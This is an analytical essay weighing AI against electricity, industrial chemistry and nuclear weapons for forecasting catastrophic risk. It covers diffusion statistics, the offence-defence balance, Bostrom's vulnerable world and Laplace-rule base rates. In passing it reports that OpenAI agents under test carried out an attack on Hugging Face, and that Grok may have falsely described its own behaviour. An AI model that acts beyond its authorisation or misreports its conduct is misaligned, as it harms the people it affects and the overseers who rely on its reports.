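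Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that countries gained lasting power from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, more than by inventing them first or dominating one new industry. The United States overtook Britain this way, helped by its broad training of engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, being a few months ahead of a rival matters less than Hendrycks and his co-authors suppose, and there is less reason to race. But Ding's theory concerns power built up over decades, so it offers less guidance on whether a sudden breakthrough could let one state disable another's infrastructure.

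### How fast AI is spreading

By some measures AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once, but access shows little about how often people use it or what for. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's software began choosing the model automatically, which suggests some barriers to diffusion are easy to remove.

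Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in less than five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% to half of factory power. But David counted the share of power that motors supplied, whereas a firm can answer yes to the Census question even if it uses AI for very little.

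The effects on output look much more like those of the early dynamo. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In a study MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. These results suggest that writing code was not the main obstacle to producing software that people want.

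The wider economy shows little disruption either. Thompson (2026), a journalist who writes about economics and technology, noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but according to Thompson, radiologists' employment and wages are still rising.

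So far, the data support the claim that AI's economic effects come slowly, even though access has spread very quickly. But the data cover only a few years, and a technology on its way to transforming the economy could look much the same at this stage. Statistics on electric motors in 1899, for example, gave little sign of the effects electrification would have in the 1920s.

### Research inside the laboratories

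AI companies report much faster change in their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures need some care because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. The study of software releases also suggests that the share of code a model writes is a poor measure of progress. In an independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

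Even so, one would expect AI to spread unusually fast within an AI company. Its employees know the technology, they can change their routines without waiting for a customer, and few regulations cover how they write code. Its programmers can start using a new model the day it is ready, without needing anything like the new factories that the dynamo required.

The most dangerous developments in AI might not depend on how quickly the wider economy adopts it. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance a long way while most firms are still working out how to use last year's models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would change less than it seems, because the limits on building and deploying powerful AI are largely outside the systems themselves, and better technical design cannot remove them. They wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that could improve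 itself. That claim is harder to defend a year later, although nobody has shown that AI can carry on AI research without people. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

### Whether slow change gives people time

Past technologies give some reason to expect adaptation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point to pedestrian road collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom, both of which increased for decades before people reduced them. Thompson lists meatpacking and coal mining in the United States among the industries that were dangerous until regulators caught up.

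The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from AI mostly belong to this family. They include job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, bias, surveillance and the erosion of trust and democracy. These harms could accumulate, and Narayanan and Kapoor take them very seriously but think them unlikely to end civilisation. Their model is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and political upheaval as well as growth.

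Time alone does not ensure a response, however. Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation happens partly by itself but usually benefits from deliberate planning. Institutions can also be as slow to protect people as they are to adopt a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, to illustrate the obstacles to diffusion, but it illustrates the obstacles to adaptation equally well.

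They rely on experience and commercial incentives to limit accidents. A company would first try an AI system where mistakes did little harm, and would not give an unreliable one control of anything important. They think nuclear power is a better comparison here than nuclear weapons. No arms race developed over nuclear power, and because people felt its accidents locally, a backlash held the industry back in many countries.

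This seems a reasonable account of how a bank or hospital would behave, but the essay explicitly excludes armed forces. Many people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are worried about those forces. A forecaster who used the essay to reject the nuclear comparison altogether would be leaving out military AI.

Their guide also states that benefits and risks come with deployment, not development. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, at least in the ordinary sense of "deployment", because it began in OpenAI's own tests and did not depend on any customer adopting the system. One could call the test a deployment, since OpenAI had put the agents to work. But under that definition, deployment can happen inside a laboratory before the public has heard of the model, and slow diffusion gives people outside no time to prepare.

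### Attackers do not have to wait

The most direct challenge to the argument concerns misuse. Thompson largely accepts what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy and calls their essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI, but he disagrees with them about risk. All general-purpose technologies create new dangers, but he thinks AI is abnormal because some of its dangerous abilities emerge without even its developers expecting them. He points to cyberattacks and biology, and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many other areas. He thinks this could justify the government stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

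Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They defended their policy views but clarified that their argument about misuse was never based on slow diffusion. An attacker, they wrote, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to cause harm. Their argument depends instead on how well society prepares and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

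This fits their earlier argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the models, because a model cannot tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. Still, the concession matters to anyone who compares AI to electricity to estimate tail risk, because a criminal with a capable model does not need to rebuild a factory, retrain a workforce or persuade a regulator.

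Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on the offence-defence balance comes mostly from computer security. Security researchers have long had automated tools that find flaws in software far faster than people can. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but the tools mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems and money to pay for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why AI that finds flaws should be different.

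Proponents of the comparison admit that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers gained a large advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Proponents expect that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also emphasise that AI does not perform every step of a biological attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and each of these requirements gives defenders a chance to intervene.

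The history of fuzzers is good evidence that powerful hacking tools need not lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about agents that can plan and carry out a whole attack, since a fuzzer only finds the flaw and a person has to do the rest. The laboratory trial with novices supports what Kapoor and Narayanan say about practical skill, at least for mid-2025 models. But their case is strongest for software, where most of their evidence comes from, and the worst outcome there is less severe than with a new pathogen because defenders can recover far faster.

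### From slow diffusion to a thin tail

For forecasting, it matters whether slow diffusion gives AI's harms a thin tail, like that of human height. Many harms from general-purpose technologies have roughly this kind of distribution. Suppose a million workplaces use AI, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills one person. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. In about 95% of years it would be between 80 and 120, and the chance of 200 or more would be less than one in a thousand trillion.

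Under these conditions, slow diffusion helps. If the number of workplaces using AI grew gradually, the toll from accidents would too, and regulators would have warning. But this gradual rise depends on the accidents being small and independent. If many workplaces used the same model, one flaw could cause failures in all of them on the same day. Slow adoption would still limit the damage, because fewer workplaces would have the model when the flaw appeared.

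Unlike the toll of accidents, the damage from an engineered pathogen does not depend on how many firms use AI. If firms took twice as long to adopt AI, the yearly toll of accidents might halve, but the chance of an attack would stay about the same, because it depends on who has access to a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. AI has to diffuse before it can raise productivity, but deployment is enough for misuse, and they agree that deployment is now nearly instant.

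Slow diffusion can even raise the risk from attacks, because defenders are often organisations that adopt new technology slowly. Suppose attackers can get a new hacking capability six months after the leading laboratory develops it, and hospitals take three years to install a defence that works. The hospitals would be exposed for two and a half years. Kapoor and Narayanan say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and that the history of electricity suggests organisations take years or decades to change. If both claims are right, the period of exposure could be long.

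There are exceptions, such as browsers that update frequently. In biology, screening by the firms that make synthetic DNA would protect everyone else, even if hospitals changed nothing. How long society is exposed therefore depends on how many organisations have to act before a defence works. That number varies between threats and cannot be inferred from the history of electricity.

The electricity comparison therefore supports a low estimate of catastrophic risk from accidents in ordinary businesses, and it is good evidence about the pace of economic change. It provides little evidence about deliberate mass killing, military AI or accidents inside laboratories. Forecasters who think extreme outcomes are unlikely in those areas need evidence about attack and defence, or about how well the laboratories control their systems.

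### The dispute over the word "normal"

Some critics reject the comparison more broadly. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, responded in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central point of disagreement. He also rejects the idea that humans are close to the limit of what is possible in tasks such as forecasting, arguing that evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible forecasts.

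Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this treats human ability as a biological fact, whereas they think it comes mainly from using tools, including AI. Better AI would often make human forecasters better too. They doubt that forecasting resembles chess, where enormous amounts of computation give the machine a decisive advantage. They decline to reply to Alexander point by point because they think the two sides start from such different assumptions that they would talk past each other.

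They have, however, made testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving money away is at most a mild case of acting against one's interests, so the result counts against the prediction but does not disprove it.

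Critics also call AI systems abnormal because of how they behave. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2025, discussed an episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of "white genocide" in conversations about other subjects. An engineer may have made a mistake while following an instruction from Musk, or Grok may have given a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, something no electric motor does. Either way, Zuckerman thought the episode showed how strange these systems already are, because companies do not program them in the traditional way.

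Narayanan and Kapoor say that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. They note that chatbots have had social effects that surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted has not materialised. They concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but thought it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. One contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that the phrase is easy to misread, since the view also seems to allow for very capable AI systems that are about as safe as people are.

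Ohm thinks the phrase is valuable because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. This is a sensible place to start, given how many confident predictions about new technologies have failed. But a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the critics are to be right, and knowing who bears the burden of proof is not enough to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

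## Technologies that are both general-purpose and weapons

People often treat the two comparisons as alternatives. In *AI Am Become Death*, Siegler asks people to stop comparing AI to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon's only purpose is to destroy, while AI has good uses as well as bad ones. He grants that nuclear technology also produces power, but says that nobody who makes the comparison is thinking of power stations.

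That isn't quite true, since Altman has proposed a regulator like the one for nuclear reactors. Siegler's contrast also depends on comparing a single product with a whole technology. A bomb is one product of nuclear fission, much as an autonomous weapon would be one product of AI. If we compare whole technologies, several seem to belong to both classes.

### Nuclear fission

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies that American military spending had done much to develop. The others were aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems.

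Fission began as a scientific discovery and quickly became a weapons project. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in 1938. When Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, the American army had already set up the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

Civilian uses of nuclear technology came later and drew heavily on military ones. President Eisenhower committed the United States to developing commercial nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, an early civilian plant, grew out of the navy's 1950 decision to develop a reactor for submarines. Seven prototype commercial plants were running by 1962, and in the mid-1970s the industry seemed ready to expand rapidly. Worries about safety,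 health and the environment stopped the growth of American capacity by the end of that decade.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, disagree with Ruttan's classification. They call nuclear power dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, but think it has too few applications to be general-purpose. Their argument seems better, because reactors mostly produce electricity, which was already a general-purpose technology. Ruttan remarks that power companies saw a reactor as "just another way to boil water", and in an earlier paper he had listed nuclear energy and electric power together as one technology. His wider thesis, that military technologies explain much of America's post-war growth, has also been questioned. *Review article: Is war necessary for economic growth?*, an assessment of his book, found the research too casual to support its conclusions.

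Fission is a poor example of a technology that is both a weapon and fully general-purpose, because the weapon stayed important but the civilian uses turned out narrower than people had hoped. A forecaster in 1954 could easily have expected fission to become both.

Computing, which has uses in every office, is a stronger example from Ruttan's list. The American army paid for ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic digital computer, completed in 1946. Its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, and computers helped to design the weapon. As late as 1960, defence purchases accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. Computers later ran the early-warning systems for nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles on their way, an error that might have helped to start a nuclear war, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false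 alarm.

### Ammonia, explosives and gas

Industrial chemistry is an even better example of a technology that is both general-purpose and a weapon. Plants need nitrogen but can't absorb it directly from the air. On 2 July 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed visitors from the chemical company BASF an apparatus that combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which farmers can use as fertiliser. It ran for about five hours, according to *Detonator of the population explosion* (Smil 1999). Carl Bosch of BASF solved the engineering problems of working at over 100 times atmospheric pressure, and commercial production began on 9 September 1913.

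Less than a year later, Germany was at war. Explosives also need nitrogen, and a blockade cut Germany off from saltpetre, the Chilean mineral that had supplied much of it. AgWeb's *Fertilizer Wars* reports that BASF's ammonia plant at Oppau started making nitrate for explosives in 1914. Erisman et al. (2008) argue in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that the process prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory.

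The same industry made chlorine. In April 1915 German troops released it from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, in the first large gas attack of the war. Haber directed the work. Of the industry's products, gas most resembled a weapon of mass destruction, but by common estimates it killed about 90,000 soldiers, around 1% of the war's military dead. Artillery killed far more, and the German guns depended on the same chemistry used to make fertiliser.

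Erisman and his co-authors link explosives made from synthetic ammonia to 100 million to 150 million deaths in 20th-century armed conflicts. The figure comes from a general tally of war deaths, so it is not an estimate of how many people would have lived without synthetic ammonia. Many of them died of hunger or disease, and armies had fought with natural nitrates long before Haber synthesized ammonia.

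Estimates of how many people the process feeds are firmer. Smil calculated in 1999 that almost two-fifths of the world's population would not exist without it, and Erisman and his colleagues put the share at 48% in 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* notes that published estimates tend to converge on a similar share.

This dependence is itself a source of tail risk. If ammonia production stopped for several years, the resulting famine could kill more than 10% of humanity. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that companies and armies could come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, which would create a similar problem.

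Ammonia has also caused industrial accidents. In September 1921 about 4,500 tonnes of stored fertiliser exploded at Oppau and killed at least 560 people. A forecaster who looked only at such accidents would conclude that the harms of industrial chemistry are local and limited, and would miss almost all of its contribution to the wars.

### Electricity and engines in war

People who lived through the spread of electricity also misjudged its effect on war. Many expected an electrical super-weapon. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. As Ding and Dafoe recount, rumours of a German "death ray" still worried the British Air Ministry in the 1930s, and it asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to investigate. He thought such a weapon unlikely and concentrated on using radio waves to detect aircraft,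 which led to radar.

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change military power only after a long delay, both through many applications at once and by making factories more productive. Electricity gave armies searchlights, telegraphs, telephones and radio, and let a warship fire all its heavy guns together from one control station. It could also help decide a battle, as at Tannenberg in August 1914, where the Russian army lacked the equipment and training to encrypt its messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

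Electricity had a larger effect on factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were building 30,000 a year by the end. American factories, by then mostly electrified, made more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War. Cheap electricity only partly explains this growth, since governments also spent enormous sums and converted civilian factories to war work.

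Those aircraft also needed the internal combustion engine. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft engines from the general-purpose class because they have few applications, whereas Ruttan includes the aircraft industry. The combustion engine has a much stronger claim to being general-purpose, since it also drives cars, tractors, ships and pumps. In war it moved tanks, supplies and bombers. On the night of 9 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. With the atomic bomb, one aircraft could do what had taken hundreds, but mass-produced engines and incendiaries had already made killing on that scale possible.

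### How the indirect harm works

A general-purpose technology can therefore cause mass death without being a weapon. It can make weapons cheaper, as electric factories did for aircraft. Telegraphs and telephones make larger armies possible by letting commanders coordinate millions of soldiers, and better farming does so by freeing men to fight. A general-purpose technology can also make wars longer, as synthetic ammonia probably did by keeping Germany supplied with explosives.

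These effects multiply one another. As a rough model, the deaths in a war are *N* × *r* × *T*, where *N* is the number of people exposed to the fighting, *r* is the chance that each dies in a given year, and *T* is the number of years the war lasts. A technology that raises each factor by half makes the toll about 3.4 times as high, and one that doubles each factor makes it eight times as high.

The same technology can cause a steady number of deaths at work and a highly unpredictable number in war. Independent workplace accidents add up, so their variation largely averages out. War deaths can instead depend on several varying factors multiplied together, and such products tend to have much heavier tails.

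The indirect route, however, causes harm only if there is a war. The industrial technologies of the last two centuries clearly increased how many people a war could kill, but it is less clear whether they made wars more frequent. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity and wants to include this harm has to estimate the chance of a war between great powers separately, because how fast factories adopted electric motors doesn't help predict it.

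Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and suggest that, if AI follows electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including its capacity to act autonomously. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early sign that some effects could come much sooner, though one break-in is far less than a general transformation of war.

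### AI as industrialisation

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, uses industrialisation to argue against treating AI as a weapon. He wrote the essay in March 2026, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analyst Ben Thompson had compared Anthropic to a private company that built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military.

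Patel replies that AI, with thousands of uses in every sector, is "closer to the process of industrialization itself" and is not a "self-contained pure weapon". He notes that industrialisation also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular destructive uses, not by letting the government seize any factory it liked, and Patel wants the same for AI. He would forbid cyberattacks, for example, whether a person or an AI system carried them out, and restrict what governments may do with AI.

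This is a reasonable argument about who should control AI, but it gives little reason to expect less harm. The risk of catastrophe from industrialisation cannot be lower than the risk from one of its products. Suppose nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity this century. Since industrialisation gave us nuclear weapons, its risk of causing a catastrophe on that scale is at least 5%. Engineered pathogens and other products could only add to that risk.

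The world wars illustrate the same point with real figures. The Second World War killed 50 million to 80 million people, roughly 2% to 4% of everyone alive when it began. That is below the 10% threshold, and whether such deaths belong in a base rate for technology is a separate question. But the deaths did not come slowly or give people time to adapt. Comparing AI with industrialisation lowers a forecaster's estimate of the risk of catastrophe only if the forecaster leaves out the wars that factories supplied.

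A better argument for a lower estimate is that industrialisation reduced some risks while creating others, because richer societies with fertiliser and modern medicine are less vulnerable to famine and disease. AI might do the same, for example by speeding up vaccine development. But the comparison doesn't show whether the danger from new weapons or the protection from greater wealth will be larger for AI.

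Patel's remedy has also had mixed success. An international declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, but Germany later released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, and the main powers largely observed it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, but no ban stopped the bombing of cities. With fission, the United States went well beyond banning a use when, in 1946, it gave a new Atomic Energy Commission authority over both civilian and military nuclear technology, as Ruttan recounts.

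Societies also had a long time to learn what new weapons could do. James Watt's first commercial steam engines, which relied on a machine for boring cannon, began operating in 1776, and the atomic bomb came 169 years later. If AI produces new weapons much faster, governments may have to write bans before seeing what the weapons can do.

Patel also rejects the nuclear comparison because many companies can build advanced AI. He concedes that a private firm should not be the only one able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers, but he does not expect that to happen, because he thinks almost anyone will be able to train equally good models within a year of the leading ones. If he is right, one company is less likely to dominate everyone else, but many people would soon have access to dangerous capabilities.

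### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a thought experiment to ask what would happen if mass destruction became cheap and widely available. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

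In this alternative history, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret further. The government could close physics departments, but the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, informants, police raids and constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down completely.

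Bostrom calls a technology of this kind a black ball. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, most of them white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one, and that surviving it would take far stronger policing or global governance than the world has now. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or global output falls by more than half for over a decade.

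The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom considers a "moderately easy" bomb, which five semi-skilled people could build in a year and which would yield a few kilotons. Such a bomb might not devastate civilisation, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

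The threshold of 15% of humanity is about 1.2 billion people today. If each bomb killed a million, reaching it through deaths alone would take 1,200 bombs. If 10 million people could build one, about one in every 8,300 of them would have to use it. But if a single pathogen could kill 1.2 billion people, one attacker would be enough. If 10 million people could make it and each independently had only a one in 10 million chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would still be about 63%.

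The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. The lack of such data is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It matters less for a sudden change like the one Bostrom describes, which would not show up in the data until after the discovery. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

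AI does not yet resemble easy nukes, because making a pathogen still takes materials and practical skill. The difficulty of producing plutonium protected the world from easy nukes even as scientific understanding improved, but better AI might well make up for a lack of skill.

AI also differs from the bomb in Bostrom's story, which has only one use and is hard to control because its ingredients have many uses. Governments would at least know that they wanted to ban the bomb and keep the glass. With AI, the system that society wants to keep could be the same one that helps the attacker.

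A few actors with large weapons and many actors with smaller ones can both cause a catastrophe, so the number of actors alone is not enough to estimate the risk. At their peak in 1986, the world's nuclear arsenals held about 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them in two countries. Bostrom describes a world in which a few powerful states would have strong reasons to strike first, for example because a new technology made missile submarines easy to track.

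### Scoring the technologies

Whether a technology is general-purpose depends on its uses, and whether it is weapon-like depends on what it could destroy or which wars it could decide. A high score on one does not imply a low score on the other, so calling AI general-purpose fills in only the first column below.

The scores are rough. The worst single event means the most deaths that one attack or accident could plausibly cause, excluding wars in which the technology only supplied the armies. An entire nuclear exchange counts as one event. The fission row covers only civilian reactors, because nuclear weapons have their own row.

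| Technology | Breadth of use | Worst single event | Actors able to cause it | Speed of spread | Material that can be controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Narrow: war and deterrence | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | A few of the nine nuclear-armed states | Slow: nine states in about 60 years | Yes: plutonium and highly enriched uranium |
| Fission (reactors) | Moderate: mainly electricity, also ships and medicine | Thousands, mostly from later cancers | Reactor operators, or a state that attacks a reactor | Rapid at first, then stalled in the United States | Yes: nuclear fuel |
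| Industrial chemistry | Very broad: food, medicine, plastics, explosives | Thousands, as in the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India | Many firms and states, and possibly terrorists | Four years from laboratory to factory for ammonia, decades to reach most farms | Partly: some toxic chemicals, but not chlorine or nitrogen |
| Electricity | Nearly universal | Hundreds or more, in a long blackout | Grid operators, saboteurs and hostile states | Decades | No |
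| Computing | Nearly universal | Few deaths directly, but a false alarm could help start a nuclear war | States with nuclear weapons and warning systems | Decades | Partly: advanced chips |
| AI | Broad and growing | Disputed: from few deaths to billions | Unknown: perhaps a few states, perhaps anyone with a capable model | Access within months, productive use much slower | Partly: chips for training, but not copies of a released model |

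## What the two historical records say about catastrophe, in numbers

Forecasters cannot estimate how likely a technology is to cause a catastrophe just from how widely people use it and how much it could destroy. They also have to count past cases, but the events people fear most have not happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no general-purpose technology has wiped out humanity. Dividing the number of events by years or by technologies therefore gives a rate of zero in both cases, though hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero.

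### The rule of succession

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If an event happened *s* times in *n* trials, or occasions when it could have happened, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it never happened, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 10% after eight trials and 1% after 98.

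The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance *p* on every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without the event is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Averaged over those values, the chance of *n* trials without the event is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + 1 such trials is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that, after *n* trials without the event, the next one also passes without it. That chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that the event happens on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

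Laplace used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. Based on five thousand years of sunrises, he put them at about 1.8 million to one in favor, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident. The rule suits a forecaster who knows only the count. We know more than that about nuclear weapons and electricity, so the results below are starting points to adjust using that other knowledge.

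### The nuclear record since 1945

No nuclear weapon was used in war between August 1945 and August 2026, a span of 81 years. With each year as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance of a use in the next year, or about 1.2%.

Reaching 2100 without a use means getting through 74 more years. The chance that the first is quiet is 82/83. If it is, *n* rises to 82 and the chance for the next year becomes 83/84, and so on up to 155/156. When we multiply these 74 fractions, each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 82/156, or about 53%. The chance of at least one use by 2100 is therefore about 47%. Holding the risk at 1.2% a year would give 59%. The rule gives less because each quiet year lowers the estimate for later years.

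A different prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 and 1. After *n* trials without an event, it gives a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the event happens on the next trial. For the next year, that is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. The chances of no use in each year through 2100 are 81.5/82, 82.5/83 and so on up to 154.5/155. Their product is about 72%, so the chance of a use by 2100 is 28%. The 81-year record gives no reason to prefer either prior, and the choice between them changes the estimate for 2100 by about 20 percentage points.

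Both figures leave out Hiroshima and Nagasaki because the count of years starts after them. Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation, counted them as one use in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. If 1945 is counted as a trial in which the event happened, there is one event in 82 trials. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 2/84, or 2.4%, for the next year and 72% by 2100.

The yearly estimates above range from 0.6% to 2.4%, but the cryptographer Martin Hellman argues that an estimate is useful here even if it is only accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. If deterrence failed once in 100 million years, about as often as an asteroid large enough to cause extinction hits the Earth, he thinks the risk would be acceptable. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, a child born today would have a worse-than-even chance of living a full life without a nuclear war. All the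 estimates above are at the dangerous end of that range.

### From one use to a catastrophe

A nuclear weapon could be used without causing a catastrophe. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* gives the example of a war with only a few high-altitude explosions, set off for their electromagnetic pulse. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a forecaster has to multiply the chance of a use by the chance that a use grows into a catastrophe, and 81 years without any use don't help estimate the second probability.

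In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked experts on global risks how likely nuclear wars of different sizes were before 2100. Rethink Priorities converted the answers to yearly rates of 0.39% for wars that kill at least a million people and 0.12% for wars that kill at least a billion, which was about 15% of humanity at the time. The ratio of these rough estimates implies that about 31% of wars that kill at least a million people go on to kill at least a billion.

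Multiplying the 47% chance of use by 31% gives about a 15% chance of a billion deaths by 2100. Using the Jeffreys figure instead of 47% gives about 9%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the 31% applies only to wars that have already killed a million people, and a single weapon fired at a remote base might kill a few hundred. If half of all uses killed fewer than a million people, the estimates would fall to about 7% and 4%.

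Those lower figures are close to forecasters' direct estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated catastrophic risks. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their median estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100. Nuclear experts gave 8%, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave 4%. This agreement only mildly supports the calculation, because the forecasters also knew about the quiet decades it is based on.

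Williams and colleagues ran their own survey on a smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median probability was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. Laplace's rule, applied in 2024, would have given a 21% chance of any nuclear use by 2045. If the respondents had accepted that figure, their medians would imply that nuclear use has about a one in four chance of killing at least 10 million people according to the experts, and about one in twenty according to the superforecasters.

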